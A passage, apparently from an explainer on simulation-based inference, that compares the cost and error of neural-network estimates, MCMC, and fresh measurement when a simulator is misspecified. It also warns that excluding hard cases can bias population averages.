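| Simulator lacks a process; both wrong 40% | 40 | 45 | 20 | 25 |

The network's answer takes the least computation for familiar cases, and MCMC takes the least where simulations are sparse. If the simulator is wrong, MCMC only adds computation, because it uses the same simulator. The best choice is then to make a new, independent measurement, or to decline to answer if that is impossible.

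If 80% of cases are familiar and the other two types make up 10% each, letting the network answer everything costs an average of 8.6 units per case. Choosing the best option for each type costs 4.3. If the developer can recognize unusual cases but not their cause, the best policy is to measure every unusual case, which brings the average cost to 5.6. Diagnosing the cause would be worthwhile if it added less than 1.3 units to the average cost across all cases.

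The error rates in such a calculation have to come from tests on shifted data or from labeled real cases. The network's estimated uncertainty could imply a 2% error rate for all three types, and the user would then accept every answer.

Withholding answers also changes which cases remain. After Eisert and colleagues' cut, for example, the remaining galaxies are those the simulator can reproduce, so their average may differ from the average for all galaxies even if every individual answer is correct. Researchers who study populations should therefore report how the excluded cases differ from the rest.
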